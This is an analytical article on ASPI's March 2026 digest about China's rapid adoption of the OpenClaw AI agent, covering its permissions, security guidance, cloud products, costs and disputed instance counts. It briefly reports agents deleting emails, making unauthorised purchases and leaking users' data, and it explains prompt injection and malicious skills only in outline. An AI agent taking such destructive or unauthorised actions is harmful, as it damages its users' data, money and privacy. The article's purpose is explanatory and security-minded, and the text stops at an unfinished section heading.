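# ASPI's March 2026 digest on OpenClaw in China: rapid adoption and lagging security controls

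## The ASPI digest and the OpenClaw agent

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that connects a language model to a person's computer and accounts, so that the model can send email, book flights or run commands as well as answer questions. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger started it in November 2025, and by the following March it was a craze in China. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, covered the craze in the 7 to 13 March edition of its weekly Cyber & Tech Digest, *US acknowledges AI is accelerating the war with Iran* (2026), which took its title from the week's other main story. Companies were selling the agent and cities were offering money for projects built on it, while central agencies warned about it and restricted its use. According to ASPI, adoption was outpacing the security controls.

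### ASPI and its digest

The Australian Government set up ASPI in 2001 and owns it outright. The Minister for Defence appoints the members of its governing council, who include nominees of the Prime Minister and the Leader of the Opposition, according to ASPI's *2025-26 Corporate Plan* (2025). Under its charter, ASPI nevertheless works independently of government, and part of its job is to give ministers advice from outside their own departments.

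Most of ASPI's funding comes from governments. Its *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025) puts revenue for the year at A$14.3 million and names its funders. Two grants from the Department of Defence, one for the Canberra office and one for an office in Washington, made up about 45% of the total. Smaller Defence contracts for workshops and research bring the department's share to a little over half. Overseas government agencies provided 10%, more than half of it from the US State Department. Technology companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Cisco and Oracle also contributed, as did arms makers such as Thales and Northrop Grumman.

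The government agreed to stop paying for ASPI's Washington office after June 2025. The core Defence grant ends on 30 June 2027, after which ASPI will have to compete for operating funds.

Several of the technology companies that fund ASPI compete with the Chinese cloud companies that appear in the OpenClaw item. That is a reason to check the item's claims, but it is not evidence that anyone shaped them. ASPI says that having a wide range of funders protects its editorial independence. It requires outside peer review only for major reports, and a weekly newsletter would hardly count as one.

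The newsletter comes from ASPI's Cyber, Technology and Security Program (CTS). CTS studies cyber security, emerging technologies, foreign interference and disinformation, and its stated aim is to influence policy debates in the Indo-Pacific. Its best-known product is probably the Critical Technology Tracker, a website that compares countries' research performance in 64 technologies. CTS published 10 of ASPI's 34 reports in 2024–25.

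ASPI's digest was still daily in December 2024, but by March 2026 it had become a weekly with one or two long items at the top and a scan of shorter news below. Each long item has the same four parts. "What happened" summarises press reports and names the outlets, "Why we're tracking this" explains why the story was included, and "What people are saying" collects a few outside comments, generally from the same press coverage. The last part, "My view", is a short opinion signed by one staff member. Fergus Ryan of CTS signed the one on OpenClaw.

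In a note at the start of the edition, ASPI says that "we use AI tools to assist with research and drafting", that staff review and edit every edition, and that they write any analysis or commentary themselves. The previous week's edition, ASPI's *China's new five-year plan pushes AI into every corner of the economy* (2026), opens with the same note, so the team did not add it for the OpenClaw story.

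On that description, an AI tool may have helped to draft the summary of events, while the argument in "My view" is Ryan's own. The two parts need different checks. The summary condenses reporting by Reuters, Bloomberg, the *South China Morning Post* and others, so errors could have come from the original reports or from the condensing. The strength of Ryan's argument depends on whether the facts support it.

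### Where OpenClaw came from

Steinberger made the first commit (a recorded change to a project's code) on 25 November 2025. Less than three months later, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his weblog that the project had 10,000 commits from 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on GitHub, the site where developers share code. A star is a bookmark, so the count indicates interest but does not show how many people installed the software.

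The agent's name changed twice in those months. Steinberger first called it Clawdbot, a play on Anthropic's language model Claude, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Hired the OpenClaw Guy* (2026) explains. It then became Moltbot and later OpenClaw, but kept the lobster in its logo.

On 15 February 2026, Steinberger announced that he was moving to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that he had been losing up to $10,000 a month on server costs and had also heard from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. In his statement, reproduced in the blog post *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026), Steinberger wrote that he wanted to build "an agent that even my mum can use" and that this would take much more thought about safety.

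OpenAI hired OpenClaw's developer, Steinberger, but did not take over the software. Steinberger planned to hand it to an independent foundation, and the project's README now lists a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, as the developer. Because the code is open source, anyone can copy, change and run it, so a company in Shenzhen could offer its own version in March 2026 without a contract with Steinberger or OpenAI.

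### One request, step by step

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans and carries out actions. For example, an agent can buy a plane ticket, while a plain chatbot only produces text about flights.

Suppose someone in Sydney sends OpenClaw a message from their phone: "Book me a flight to Melbourne on Friday morning and email the itinerary to my sister." The sequence below follows OpenClaw's documentation, which the developers revise as the software changes, so some default settings may differ from those of March 2026. *Agent loop* divides a run into taking in the message, assembling context, calling the model, using tools, replying and saving a record.

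1. The message arrives at the Gateway, a background program on the user's own computer or on a rented server. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* provides for one Gateway per machine, which holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and other chat services. The Gateway checks who is writing. By default a stranger receives a pairing code, and the Gateway ignores the stranger's message until the owner approves it. For this step OpenClaw needs access to the user's chat account.

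2. The Gateway puts together the text that the model will receive: the request, the earlier conversation, some standing instructions and notes from memory. Memory here means ordinary text files on disk. In current versions, as OpenClaw's *Memory overview* sets out, one file holds the user's preferences, another holds lasting facts and decisions, and dated files hold daily notes. That is how the model can "know" that this user likes an aisle seat. OpenClaw therefore needs to read files full of personal detail.

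3. The Gateway sends this text to a language model. The user chooses which one: a model that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic hosts, or one on the user's own hardware. The model returns either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request for OpenClaw to do something, in this case to open an airline's website. The user needs an account with the model's provider, which typically charges by the token, the small unit of text (often a piece of a word) in which the industry measures model use. With a hosted model, the user's messages and notes also leave the machine.

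4. OpenClaw carries out the tool call and passes the result back to the model, which returns the next call. The fares come back, the model picks one, and further calls fill in the passenger's name and pay. Every round uses more tokens, so an agent can get through far more of them than a chatbot answering the same person. This step needs a web browser, probably one already logged in to the airline, and a payment card.

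5. The model calls for an email to the sister, and OpenClaw sends it. That takes access to the user's mail account. A confirmation then goes back to the phone.

6. OpenClaw saves a transcript of the session to disk. It may add the trip to its memory files, and it can schedule a job for later, such as checking in on Thursday, which will run after the conversation is over. It needs permission to write files and to start work with nobody present.

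An OpenClaw user might not see any of the agent's intermediate steps. In the setup that OpenClaw's developers document for a single trusted user, the agent can run commands on the computer without asking for approval. The developers describe this as a deliberate choice for convenience. By default, a run can last up to 48 hours.

The Gateway adds skills while assembling the text for the model. A skill is an add-on that gives the agent a new ability. OpenClaw's *Skills* defines it as a file of written instructions that teaches the agent how and when to use its tools. A flight-booking skill might explain which site to search first and how to read the baggage rules. A skill needs no permissions of its own, because the model follows the instructions with whatever access the agent already has. People can download skills written by strangers, and OpenClaw's developers advise them to treat such files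 as untrusted code and to read them first. The developers use "plugin" for a separate kind of add-on, program code that runs inside the Gateway. The digest may well mean both skills and plugins when it mentions malicious "plugins".

An instance is one running copy of OpenClaw. Reports on the agent's spread often cite the number of instances, which can differ from the number of users. One person may run two instances, one at home and one on a rented server, while a whole office may share a single instance. Everyone who can message a shared instance can direct it to use the same permissions.

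### Why usefulness and exposure grow together

If the agent loses any one permission, part of the flight request fails. For example, it can't book the flight without the browser or email the sister without the mail account. Introducing Steinberger in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Lex Fridman says that the agent's power comes largely from the access people give it, and that the same access makes it dangerous. Fridman, who admires the project, calls an agent with system-level access "a security minefield".

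People grant access by account or tool, and very rarely by task. The user wanted to send one email to one relative, but mail access broad enough to manage an inbox would also let the agent read or delete ten years of correspondence and, in many cases, reset passwords on other services. A browser logged in to the airline may also be logged in to the bank. Permission to run commands is broader still, because a command can do nearly anything the user could do at the keyboard. Each new ability therefore makes the agent a little more useful but often much riskier, whether through a mistake or through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

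However, some exposure does not make the agent more useful. A Gateway that anyone on the internet can reach without a password is no better at tasks such as booking flights than one that accepts connections only from its own machine. Running the agent on a separate computer with its own browser profile and accounts takes some effort, but keeps it away from personal files such as family photographs. OpenClaw's developers recommend such measures, and tell users to begin with "the smallest access that still works" and widen it as they gain confidence. They also write that no setup is perfectly secure.

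Careful configuration can therefore remove unnecessary risk, but stricter settings eventually remove abilities too. The same security guide offers a quick locked-down configuration that limits the agent to messaging tools and blocks commands and file access. This is a sensible place to start, but the request for a Melbourne flight would almost certainly fail under it, and the user would have to restore some of the agent's access.

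All of these measures are guardrails. In the debate about OpenClaw, the word can mean a technical limit in the software, official guidance that people are free to ignore, or a binding rule that an authority can enforce.

Technical limits vary considerably in strength. OpenClaw's developers describe instructions to the model, such as "never pay for anything without asking", as "soft guidance only", because the model may fail to follow them or an attacker may persuade it to ignore them. Saving an instruction in the agent's memory does not make it more binding. Firm limits come from settings outside the model: a list of forbidden tools, a prompt that requires a person to approve each command, or a sandbox, which isolates the agent so that it can do little damage to the rest of the machine. In the documented setup, the sandbox is off by default, and the design lets whoever runs the instance disable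 the other limits too. This gives flexibility to users who understand the settings, but an office worker or a retiree who has paid someone else to install the agent may never learn that the settings exist.

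## What the digest said about OpenClaw in China

Early in its item, ASPI says that office workers, retirees and students had taken up OpenClaw, which began as a tool for developers. Fergus Ryan, a senior analyst at ASPI, ends his signed comment with a question about users like them. The item is about 550 words long, and more than half of it summarises other people's journalism.

### The report of events

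In the "What happened" section, ASPI condensed stories from Reuters, Bloomberg, the *South China Morning Post* (SCMP), *MIT Technology Review* and The Information, an American technology news site.

| What ASPI reported | Outlet it named |
|---|---|
| Early adopters sell installation, tutoring and hardware | MIT Technology Review |
| Founders race to build products on OpenClaw | The Information |
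| "Raising a lobster" spreads to office workers, retirees and students | SCMP |
| Six Chinese technology companies launch hosting or similar services | Bloomberg, SCMP |
| Four cities propose subsidies of up to 10 million yuan | Reuters, SCMP |
| The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) warns about misconfigured copies | Reuters |
| CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, gives a more detailed warning | SCMP |
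| Some state agencies, banks and state-owned firms must restrict or report installations | Bloomberg |
| Universities begin to prohibit the agent | SCMP |
| A state research academy starts work on standards for such agents | SCMP |

ASPI cites the SCMP, a Hong Kong newspaper that Alibaba bought in 2016, in six of the digest's ten entries, and it is the only source for four of them. ASPI cites no official document, although CNCERT had posted its warning on WeChat (The Hacker News, 2026).

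ASPI left out two parts of CNCERT's warning. It lists three dangers: prompt injection, files lost because the agent misread a command, and malicious plugins that steal credentials. Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center issued risk warning* includes a fourth, attacks through vulnerabilities that researchers had already disclosed. CNCERT also called OpenClaw's default security settings "inherently weak", in The Hacker News's translation. On settings, ASPI mentions only MIIT's concern about misconfigured copies, which sounds like a problem for people who change the settings badly. If the defaults are weak, people who change nothing are exposed too, so Ryan left out one of the better pieces of evidence for his own case.

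A few details became less accurate when the digest condensed them. ASPI credits Tencent with "at least three products", but one was a free set-up event in Shenzhen. It gives one subsidy ceiling for all four cities, whereas Fortune (2026) reported up to 10 million yuan in Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, and up to 5 million in Wuxi.

The digest's condensing matters more in its account of the restrictions on state bodies. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, reprinted Bloomberg's full report as *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Bloomberg relied on people who asked to remain anonymous, and neither MIIT nor the commission that oversees state-owned firms immediately answered its questions. Parashuraman's summary for Reuters, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), added that Reuters could not immediately verify the story. ASPI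 names Bloomberg as its source but omits these caveats and states as fact that state bodies "have now been told" to act.

One person told Bloomberg that the ban also covered the families of military personnel. ASPI wrote that it extended to military families "in at least one case", mistaking the number of sources for the number of cases. In mid-March, Bloomberg's story was less certain than ASPI made it sound, though it may well be right, and anonymous sourcing is normal for reporting on private notices inside Chinese state bodies.

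### Why ASPI tracked the story

In the unsigned section "Why we're tracking this", ASPI moves from reporting to judgement. It says "local promotion, corporate opportunism and central risk control" are colliding over a tool whose safe and lasting uses are still unclear. It adds that Chinese companies can adapt and sell an open-source product within days, and that OpenClaw's broad access to a computer raises the security stakes.

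Three short comments from outside experts follow. Two doubt that the agent is as important as the excitement suggests, and the third is about the split between local and central government. None discusses what protects ordinary users, so the item includes no outside support for Ryan's main point.

### Ryan's argument

Ryan's comment in ASPI's digest is six sentences long. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it goes roughly like this:

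1. China has generally been more willing than most governments to regulate AI risks early.
2. With OpenClaw, that habit ran into intense competitive pressure, and the craze moved so fast that security warnings "barely kept pace".
3. Local governments are subsidising the same tool that central agencies are banning in sensitive sectors.
4. The tool needs unusually broad access, and users have already reported deleted emails, unauthorised purchases and exposed credentials.
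5. Beijing's restrictions reach only state agencies, banks and the military.
6. Therefore millions of ordinary users and private firms are running the tool with no enforceable guardrails.

Ryan asks what happens to these users and assumes, without quite asserting it, that they have "no enforceable guardrails at all". Because he says "enforceable", he can accept that MIIT and CNCERT had warned users in official guidance, which people could ignore, and still say that no binding rule protected most users.

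The conclusion depends mainly on Ryan's claim about how far Beijing's restrictions reach, but also on an unstated assumption that only rules aimed at OpenClaw count. China's general laws on cyber security and personal data bind a company whatever software it runs. Ryan may think these laws are too blunt to control AI agents, but he doesn't mention them.

He gives no example of China's early regulation, but its binding rules for public generative AI services, in force by August 2023, are one. Early regulation of one AI risk doesn't imply early regulation of all of them, though, and China may be slower to control software that can delete all the email in a user's inbox than to control the political content of chatbots. In the previous week's edition, ASPI had noted that China was pushing AI into everyday services while keeping guardrails on "politically sensitive uses and other social risks".

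*How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China's AI Commitment* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that dozens of Chinese technology companies released similar tools within a few weeks. This intense competition may have held regulators back, or officials may simply have needed time to study OpenClaw, which was only a few months old in March. One week's news can't settle this, because both explanations predict light rules at the start. If officials only needed time, binding rules should follow once they have studied the tool, while continued competitive pressure would tend to delay or weaken such rules.

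Ryan slightly overstates the contrast between subsidies and bans. ASPI wrote in its summary of events that cities "have proposed" money for projects built around OpenClaw, while Ryan's comment says local governments "are offering" subsidies for the tool itself. Some of the notices that The Star describes required only prior approval, so "banning" covers just part of what central agencies did. A city can also pay a start-up to build something with OpenClaw without contradicting a state bank that keeps the agent off its office computers. The policies are still in tension, because subsidies encourage more firms to run software that central agencies consider risky.

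ASPI cites no source for its list of harms. In a well-known case, described in an account published by Fudan University in Shanghai, the agent deleted emails belonging to a safety specialist at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had tried it on a simulated mail system for weeks before letting it into her real inbox. Her case supports Ryan's point that the danger is real, but she was not a user in China. Evidence from China came a little later, on 29 March, when The Wire China reported complaints from Chinese users that their agents had given strangers important data, including sensitive personal information.

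### Who the restrictions reached

ASPI's summary includes state-owned firms in general among the restricted bodies, but a few paragraphs later, the only firms Ryan mentions are banks. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) also omits other state-owned firms, although the story's first sentence refers to "state-run enterprises". The difference is considerable because China's state-owned firms also include its big oil, power and telecoms companies.

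Ryan also says the ban covers the armed forces. ASPI's summary mentions military families but not the forces themselves. Ryan presumably inferred that a ban covering soldiers' families covers soldiers too, which is reasonable.

ASPI reports that universities had begun to issue "outright prohibitions", but Ryan does not mention them in his comment. He was writing about Beijing's restrictions, and the universities may have acted on their own. But a university can enforce its rules against its staff and students, and students are among the ordinary users ASPI describes. So "no enforceable guardrails at all" is too strong for some of those users, at least on campus, and for people who work for a state-owned firm that received a notice. The gap Ryan describes still covers most private companies and anyone who runs the agent on their own computer at home.

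### How many people used it

Ryan writes of "millions of ordinary users and private firms", but the ASPI item gives no count of users. Its only attendance or user figure is the crowd of nearly a thousand at Tencent's event. Anna Wu of the investment firm Van Eck, an expert ASPI quotes, complains about the lack of good usage data when discussing one-person companies.

The newsletter China Innovation Watch reported that Tencent Cloud had passed 100,000 OpenClaw users on Lighthouse, its service for renting small servers. That figure covers only one service from one company, so it doesn't contradict Ryan. If each of the six companies in ASPI's summary had that many users, the total would be 600,000, not counting people who installed the agent on their own machines. A total in the millions is therefore possible, but Ryan gives no evidence for it.

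His worry about unprotected users would be justified even if there weren't millions of them, because a hundred thousand people with a badly secured agent in their email would be a real problem. The number of users matters more for judging how far the authorities had fallen behind adoption.

### Two headings, two emphases

ASPI put two different headings on the same story. The edition's subtitle, "OpenClaw adoption races ahead of security guardrails in China", suggests that regulators have fallen behind. The heading on the item itself is "China embraces OpenClaw as Beijing tightens security controls", which suggests that they are actively responding.

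Both headings can be true, because a government can keep tightening its controls and still lag behind. The item's summary of events fits the second heading better, since a full paragraph describes warnings, bans and work on standards. Ryan's comment falls somewhere between the two, because warnings that "barely kept pace" did, literally, keep pace.

The authorities were also doing slightly more than ASPI recorded. On 13 March, the last day of the week the edition covers, *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw* (Zhao, 2026) reported another warning, this one from a centre under the Ministry of Public Security, about instances that anyone could reach from the public internet. The story may have appeared too late for ASPI to include. Counting MIIT and CNCERT, at least three central bodies had warned the public by the end of that week.

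ASPI doesn't measure how fast OpenClaw was spreading or date each official step, so it doesn't show that adoption was racing ahead. The subtitle's "guardrails" is also a looser term than Ryan's "enforceable guardrails". Official warnings arrived within weeks of the craze, but no binding rules written for this kind of agent covered most private users. The subtitle is therefore much easier to defend if "guardrails" means only binding rules.

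### No stated geopolitical consequence

The OpenClaw item makes no claim about China's rivals or neighbours, even though the digest covers "cyber, technology, and geopolitics" and its publisher is a strategic policy institute. The item mentions no risk to Australia, no advantage over the United States and no foreign government that might exploit the agent. The same edition's "Strategic competition" section of short news items doesn't include OpenClaw.

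ASPI comes closest to a geopolitical argument when it remarks that Chinese companies can turn an open-source product into a commercial one in days. A reader could build such an argument on this observation about competitive strength, but ASPI doesn't. It also passed over relevant material in the Bloomberg report that The Star reprinted, where the journalists connect the restrictions with Xi Jinping's view of data as a pillar of national security and with Beijing's alarm about foreign actors who target Chinese datasets. Ryan is concerned with governance inside China, specifically who is protected and by which rules.

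ASPI's writers sometimes spell out wider consequences. In *US export controls on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lifted* (2026), the edition for 27 June to 3 July, Gatra Priyandita draws lessons for Australia from an American decision to restrict two AI models and then release them. An item in the same edition on AI and jobs in China refers to consequences for "every government now drafting AI employment policy".

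### Later editions

ASPI doesn't seem to have covered OpenClaw regularly since March. The two long items in the edition for 27 June to 3 July are about export controls and Chinese jobs. ASPI's *Introducing the Early Edition* (2026), which covers 14 to 21 July, has plenty of news about Chinese AI models but none about OpenClaw. The long item in the edition for 14 to 21 August (ASPI, 2026) is about Australia's data centres. These are three of more than twenty editions since March, so a follow-up may have appeared in another.

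Ryan returned to a similar subject in the item on jobs, which he also signed. There ASPI describes China as combining "maximum-speed adoption" of AI with "shock absorbers only a party-state can deploy", such as court rulings against employers who replace workers with AI. Ryan calls the companies' pledges untested and notes that the rulings are case-by-case, but gives Beijing some credit for preparing. In July he doubted whether the state's protections would work, whereas in March he had suggested that most OpenClaw users had no enforceable protection.

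## Tencent and other companies bring OpenClaw to the public

On Friday 6 March 2026, the day before the week ASPI's digest covers, engineers from Tencent's cloud business put up booths outside its Shenzhen headquarters and installed OpenClaw for anyone who queued. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, did not charge for the help. The line stretched across the north plaza, according to China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw’s China frenzy* (2026). People had brought laptops, mini PCs and home storage drives, and a few had flown in from Hangzhou the previous evening. The queue included a nine-year-old and a retired aviation engineer.

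The usual attendance figure of nearly 1,000 comes from the state broadcaster CGTN, and Gordon (2026) gives the same number in *‘Raise a lobster’*. CNBC's *Lobster buffet* (2026) reports that Tencent helped "hundreds" of people. Both can be right, since some people who queued may not have had OpenClaw installed. Either figure is tiny for a company of Tencent's size, and the event probably mattered more as publicity. The search company Baidu held a similar session at its Beijing headquarters on 11 March, and Tencent held another on 21 March.

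### What the companies launched

Caixin's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026) reports that Tencent Cloud had spent weeks on a one-click template. The template lets customers rent a small server with OpenClaw already set up. On 10 March, Tencent announced a suite of OpenClaw products under the name "lobster special forces". The suite includes QClaw, which lets people direct the agent from a WeChat chat window, and WorkBuddy, an agent for office work.

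Tencent's chatbot, Yuanbao, trailed ByteDance's Doubao, with 109 million users to Doubao's 315 million, according to figures that Gordon takes from The Information. An agent inside WeChat would let Tencent reach people who had never opened Yuanbao.

The other large companies differed mainly in where they ran the agent. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offered ArkClaw through a web browser, and Baidu did the same with DuClaw. Alibaba's JVS Claw is a phone app for people who can't code, while its Wukong platform handles business tasks such as research and editing. In all of these products, the company does most of the technical work for the user. Running the agent in the cloud can also make it safer, because a copy in an isolated part of Baidu's cloud can't access the files on someone's laptop. But engineers at ByteDance's cloud unit told Caixin that moving to the cloud doesn't by itself remove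 the risk.

MiniMax and Zhipu make language models and lack the big companies' cloud businesses. MiniMax released MaxClaw, and Zhipu released a version of OpenClaw with more than 50 preinstalled skills. Zhipu also ran training sessions where, according to a Reuters report republished as *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers*, a 60-year-old praised the agent's practical uses. OpenClaw appealed to firms like these because it created demand for their models. ETO's *OpenClaw takes China by storm* (2026), summarising a Chinese trade article, reports that OpenClaw brought MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, heavy token use without the expense of winning consumers one by one.

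Businesses had their own reason to try OpenClaw, which can operate old software by looking at the screen and clicking buttons as a person would. Large Chinese enterprises run more than 150 IT systems on average, and about 60% of these are old platforms that other software can't connect to, according to figures from the Chinese outlet TMTPost cited by China Innovation Watch. OpenClaw is slow, and might take three to five minutes to export a report that an agent with a direct connection could export in about five seconds. But building a direct connection could require months of work on a system that nobody maintains any more.

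### Free software, billed servers

OpenClaw is free to download, and Tencent's documentation describes the cloud app as free too, but adds that "Cloud servers and APIs are billed based on actual usage." OpenClaw sends text to a model through an API (application programming interface), and the model's owner meters that usage.

TMTPost compared the strategy with China Telecom's in the early 2000s, when it used PHS, a cheap and rather limited mobile phone service, to sign up customers who then paid monthly fees. The comparison seems fair, because Tencent pays for an engineer's time once per free installation, then collects server rent for as long as the customer keeps the agent running.

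Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) translates blogger Yuan Guoxing's estimate of what it costs to run OpenClaw. By that estimate, a basic cloud server would cost 50 to 200 yuan a month (about $7 to $29). Tokens from a cheap Chinese model would add 30 to 80 yuan a month for very light use, but serious work could cost tens or even hundreds of yuan a day. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reproduces a 6 March post about a user who installed OpenClaw on Tencent Cloud in the morning and then saw a stream of small charges add up to more than 200 yuan. The complaint is unverified, and the post's explanation for the charges is only a guess.

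OpenClaw's token costs are so high because a language model retains nothing between calls. For each new step, OpenClaw must resend the whole job, including everything that has happened so far.

The earlier request to book a flight to Melbourne and email the itinerary shows how an agent can use far more tokens than a chatbot. In round, illustrative numbers, a chatbot that answers one question about flights might read 500 tokens and write 500, or 1,000 in total. An agent might start with 10,000 tokens of instructions, memory notes and skills, add 2,000 at every step (mostly text from the airline's web pages), and call the model 20 times to finish the job. The first call would send 10,000 tokens, the second 12,000 and the twentieth 48,000. All 20 calls would send 580,000 tokens, or 580 times the chatbot's total.

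In general, if the starting text is B tokens, each step adds d, and the job takes n calls, the model reads

nB + d × n(n − 1)/2

tokens. Because of the second term, long jobs cost disproportionately more. If the airline's website is awkward and the agent needs 40 calls, the total is 1.96 million tokens, more than three times as many for twice the steps. Many providers charge less for text that the model has already processed, so the bill grows more slowly than the token count, but it still grows.

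Published ratios of agent to chat token use vary. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine* (2026) says that an agent can need five to thirty times as many tokens per task as a chat. But it also gives absolute figures of hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens for the agent and thousands for the chat, which imply a ratio of a hundred or more. The flight example fits the absolute figures better. At the high end, TMTPost estimates that a heavy user uses 50 million tokens a day.

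At such volumes, token prices matter a great deal, and Chinese models are cheap. Yang Fangxian, the founder of 53AI, told Caixin that two OpenClaw tasks cost about 1 yuan (14 cents) with a Chinese model and $9 with a foreign one. His example may be extreme, since that gap of more than sixty times is much wider than the five to twenty times that the Council on Foreign Relations cites from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

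Moonshot earned more revenue from its Kimi K2.5 model in 20 days than in all of 2025, according to China Innovation Watch. MiniMax's shares rose 27.4% in the week of the craze, and the company was briefly worth more than Baidu. Higher revenue may not make these companies profitable, however, because selling more tokens also means paying for more computing. MiniMax had just reported a net loss of $1.8 billion for 2025 on revenue of $79 million.

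### The installation trade

Sellers on the shopping sites Taobao and Xianyu also made money from the difficulty of setting up OpenClaw, charging 100 to 500 yuan to install it remotely. The busiest Taobao shop took more than 1,000 orders. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a programmer in Beijing began installing it as a side job, and within weeks the business had more than 100 employees and had handled 7,000 orders. If those customers paid Taobao prices, the orders brought in 0.7 to 3.5 million yuan, a modest sum for a staff of that size.

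Larger firms soon moved into the same trade. On 10 March the online retailer JD.com began selling remote installation by a Lenovo support team for 399 yuan. Meanwhile, the one-click versions from Tencent, Zhipu and others were reducing the need for installers.

A column in the Taipei Times (2026) argued that the queues for help with OpenClaw were evidence only of the agent's difficulty, not of demand for it, because people who could use it easily would not have queued. By early April, according to the same column, installers were earning money by removing OpenClaw or recovering files it had deleted. The columnist attributed much of the hype to fear of missing out. Curiosity also played a part. *Building AI bots becomes the latest viral craze in China* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports from a packed rooftop bar in Beijing where guests had brought their laptops to learn about OpenClaw.

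Jiang Yunhui thought the agent was still a proof of concept, a working demonstration that something is possible rather than a product ordinary people can rely on. The trade in removing the agent fits that view well. Some users did find real work for it, such as answering takeaway customers and translating livestreams, but these are narrow, repetitive jobs, and a business owner can check the results. They don't show that a retiree with no particular task in mind would get much out of it.

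### How many copies were running

The most widely quoted adoption figures come from SecurityScorecard, an American cybersecurity firm. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the firm counted 85,000 active OpenClaw instances in China in mid-March, compared with 48,900 in the United States.

*Beyond the Hype* describes an earlier count that SecurityScorecard made in February. OpenClaw has a browser-based control panel. When the panel is reachable from the internet, anyone who contacts its address receives the page, including the lobster icon for the browser tab. The firm scanned the internet for that icon, using a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file) to recognise it, then looked up which company hosted each address and where. A search by page title had found 24,034 instances, and the icon search raised the total to 40,214 within a day. The firm put 37% of the exposed instances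 in China.

SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* describes a public dashboard that the firm refreshes every 15 minutes. The March figures very likely came from that dashboard. If so, "active instances" means copies whose control panel strangers could reach.

Such a scan misses most copies on home computers, because household routers normally block outside connections and careful users restrict the control panel to the computer itself. It probably also misses many users of hosted products such as ArkClaw, because ByteDance doesn't need to expose each customer's control panel to the internet. Tencent Cloud's 100,000 users on rented servers alone outnumber the copies that SecurityScorecard found in all of China.

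The scan therefore finds mainly rented servers with loose settings, which could distort the comparison between countries. Chinese companies were pushing customers towards rented servers. If Americans more often ran the agent on a computer at home, the scan would have missed more of them, and China's lead would look bigger than it was. A server's location also doesn't reliably show where its user is. SecurityScorecard found 45% of the exposed instances on Alibaba Cloud but only 37% in China, so some of the Alibaba instances must have been in other countries.

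The firm seems to have rushed its February numbers too. It lists the hosting companies behind 4,574 addresses, but the entries add up to more than 7,100. The counts are good enough to show that OpenClaw was spreading quickly, though not to support a precise ranking.

Other counts differ from SecurityScorecard's, often by a lot. Censys, another company that scans the internet, published its first count in *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026). Two months later, CyberDesserts ran a stricter search of Censys data for *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026). Etay Maor of the security firm Cato Networks also checked Censys live during an interview, which Claw Times (2026) summarises. The highest total comes from a public "watchboard" that fanweixiao describes in *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, on a page that also advertises a hosting service for agents.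 *OpenClaw faces scrutiny as RCE risk, MIIT curbs surface* (2026), from the news feed of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, attributes a much lower figure for China to the country's National Cybersecurity Notification Center.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the count | Worldwide | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | over 21,000 | second place | first place |
| February | SecurityScorecard | about 42,900 | 37% | not given |
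| Mid-March | SecurityScorecard, in the Council on Foreign Relations article | not given | 85,000 | 48,900 |
| Mid-March | Notification Center, according to MEXC | over 200,000 | 23,000 | not given |
| Late March | Maor, in Claw Times | about 500,000 | not given | not given |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | about half, on three Chinese clouds | not given |
| Undated | fanweixiao | 605,904 | 345,097 | 151,562 |

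Maor and CyberDesserts both drew on Censys data within about a week of each other, but Maor's total is eight times as high. CyberDesserts counted only machines that Censys had identified as OpenClaw and contacted within the previous day or so. Maor presumably used a looser search. *OpenClaw draws review amid China uptake, ClawJacked risk* notes that no named authority had confirmed the Notification Center's figure or explained the method behind it.

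CyberDesserts also argues that exposure fell by 53% between February and the end of March, from a peak of 135,000 in SecurityScorecard's data to 63,070 in Censys's. This is doubtful because SecurityScorecard's mid-March figures for China and the United States alone add up to 133,900, almost the whole of that peak. Either the fall happened in about two weeks or, more likely, much of it comes from comparing two companies' scans. Even a real fall would show only that people had closed their control panels to the internet, which they can do without giving up the agent.

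### Claims of tens of millions

Some websites give far larger numbers. Developments Today's *From Side Project to 7,000 Orders*, a rewrite of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, says that China has tens of millions of heavy users of advanced AI tools. That figure covers Chinese AI products in general, but a reader could easily mistake it for a count of OpenClaw users because the article is about OpenClaw. ThreatCluster's *Security Concerns Arise Over China's OpenClaw AI Adoption* says that OpenClaw itself has over 600 million users in China, which is almost certainly the number of people there who use any generative AI.

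Download figures make such totals hard to believe. Developers distribute OpenClaw through npm, a public library of software packages, where weekly downloads peaked at a little over 1.5 million in mid-March. That figure is worldwide and counts downloads rather than people. OpenClaw's developers were releasing a new version about every two days, so one person who installed every release could account for three or four downloads a week. However, the figure excludes downloads from domestic copies of npm, which many Chinese programmers use, and people using QClaw or DuClaw don't need npm at all.

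Thus, a fairly safe estimate is that several hundred thousand people in China were using OpenClaw in March. Fergus Ryan's figure of "millions" is higher than any count of instances, though it may be right if it includes the products that Chinese companies built on OpenClaw. No source supports an estimate of tens of millions.

### The decline by September

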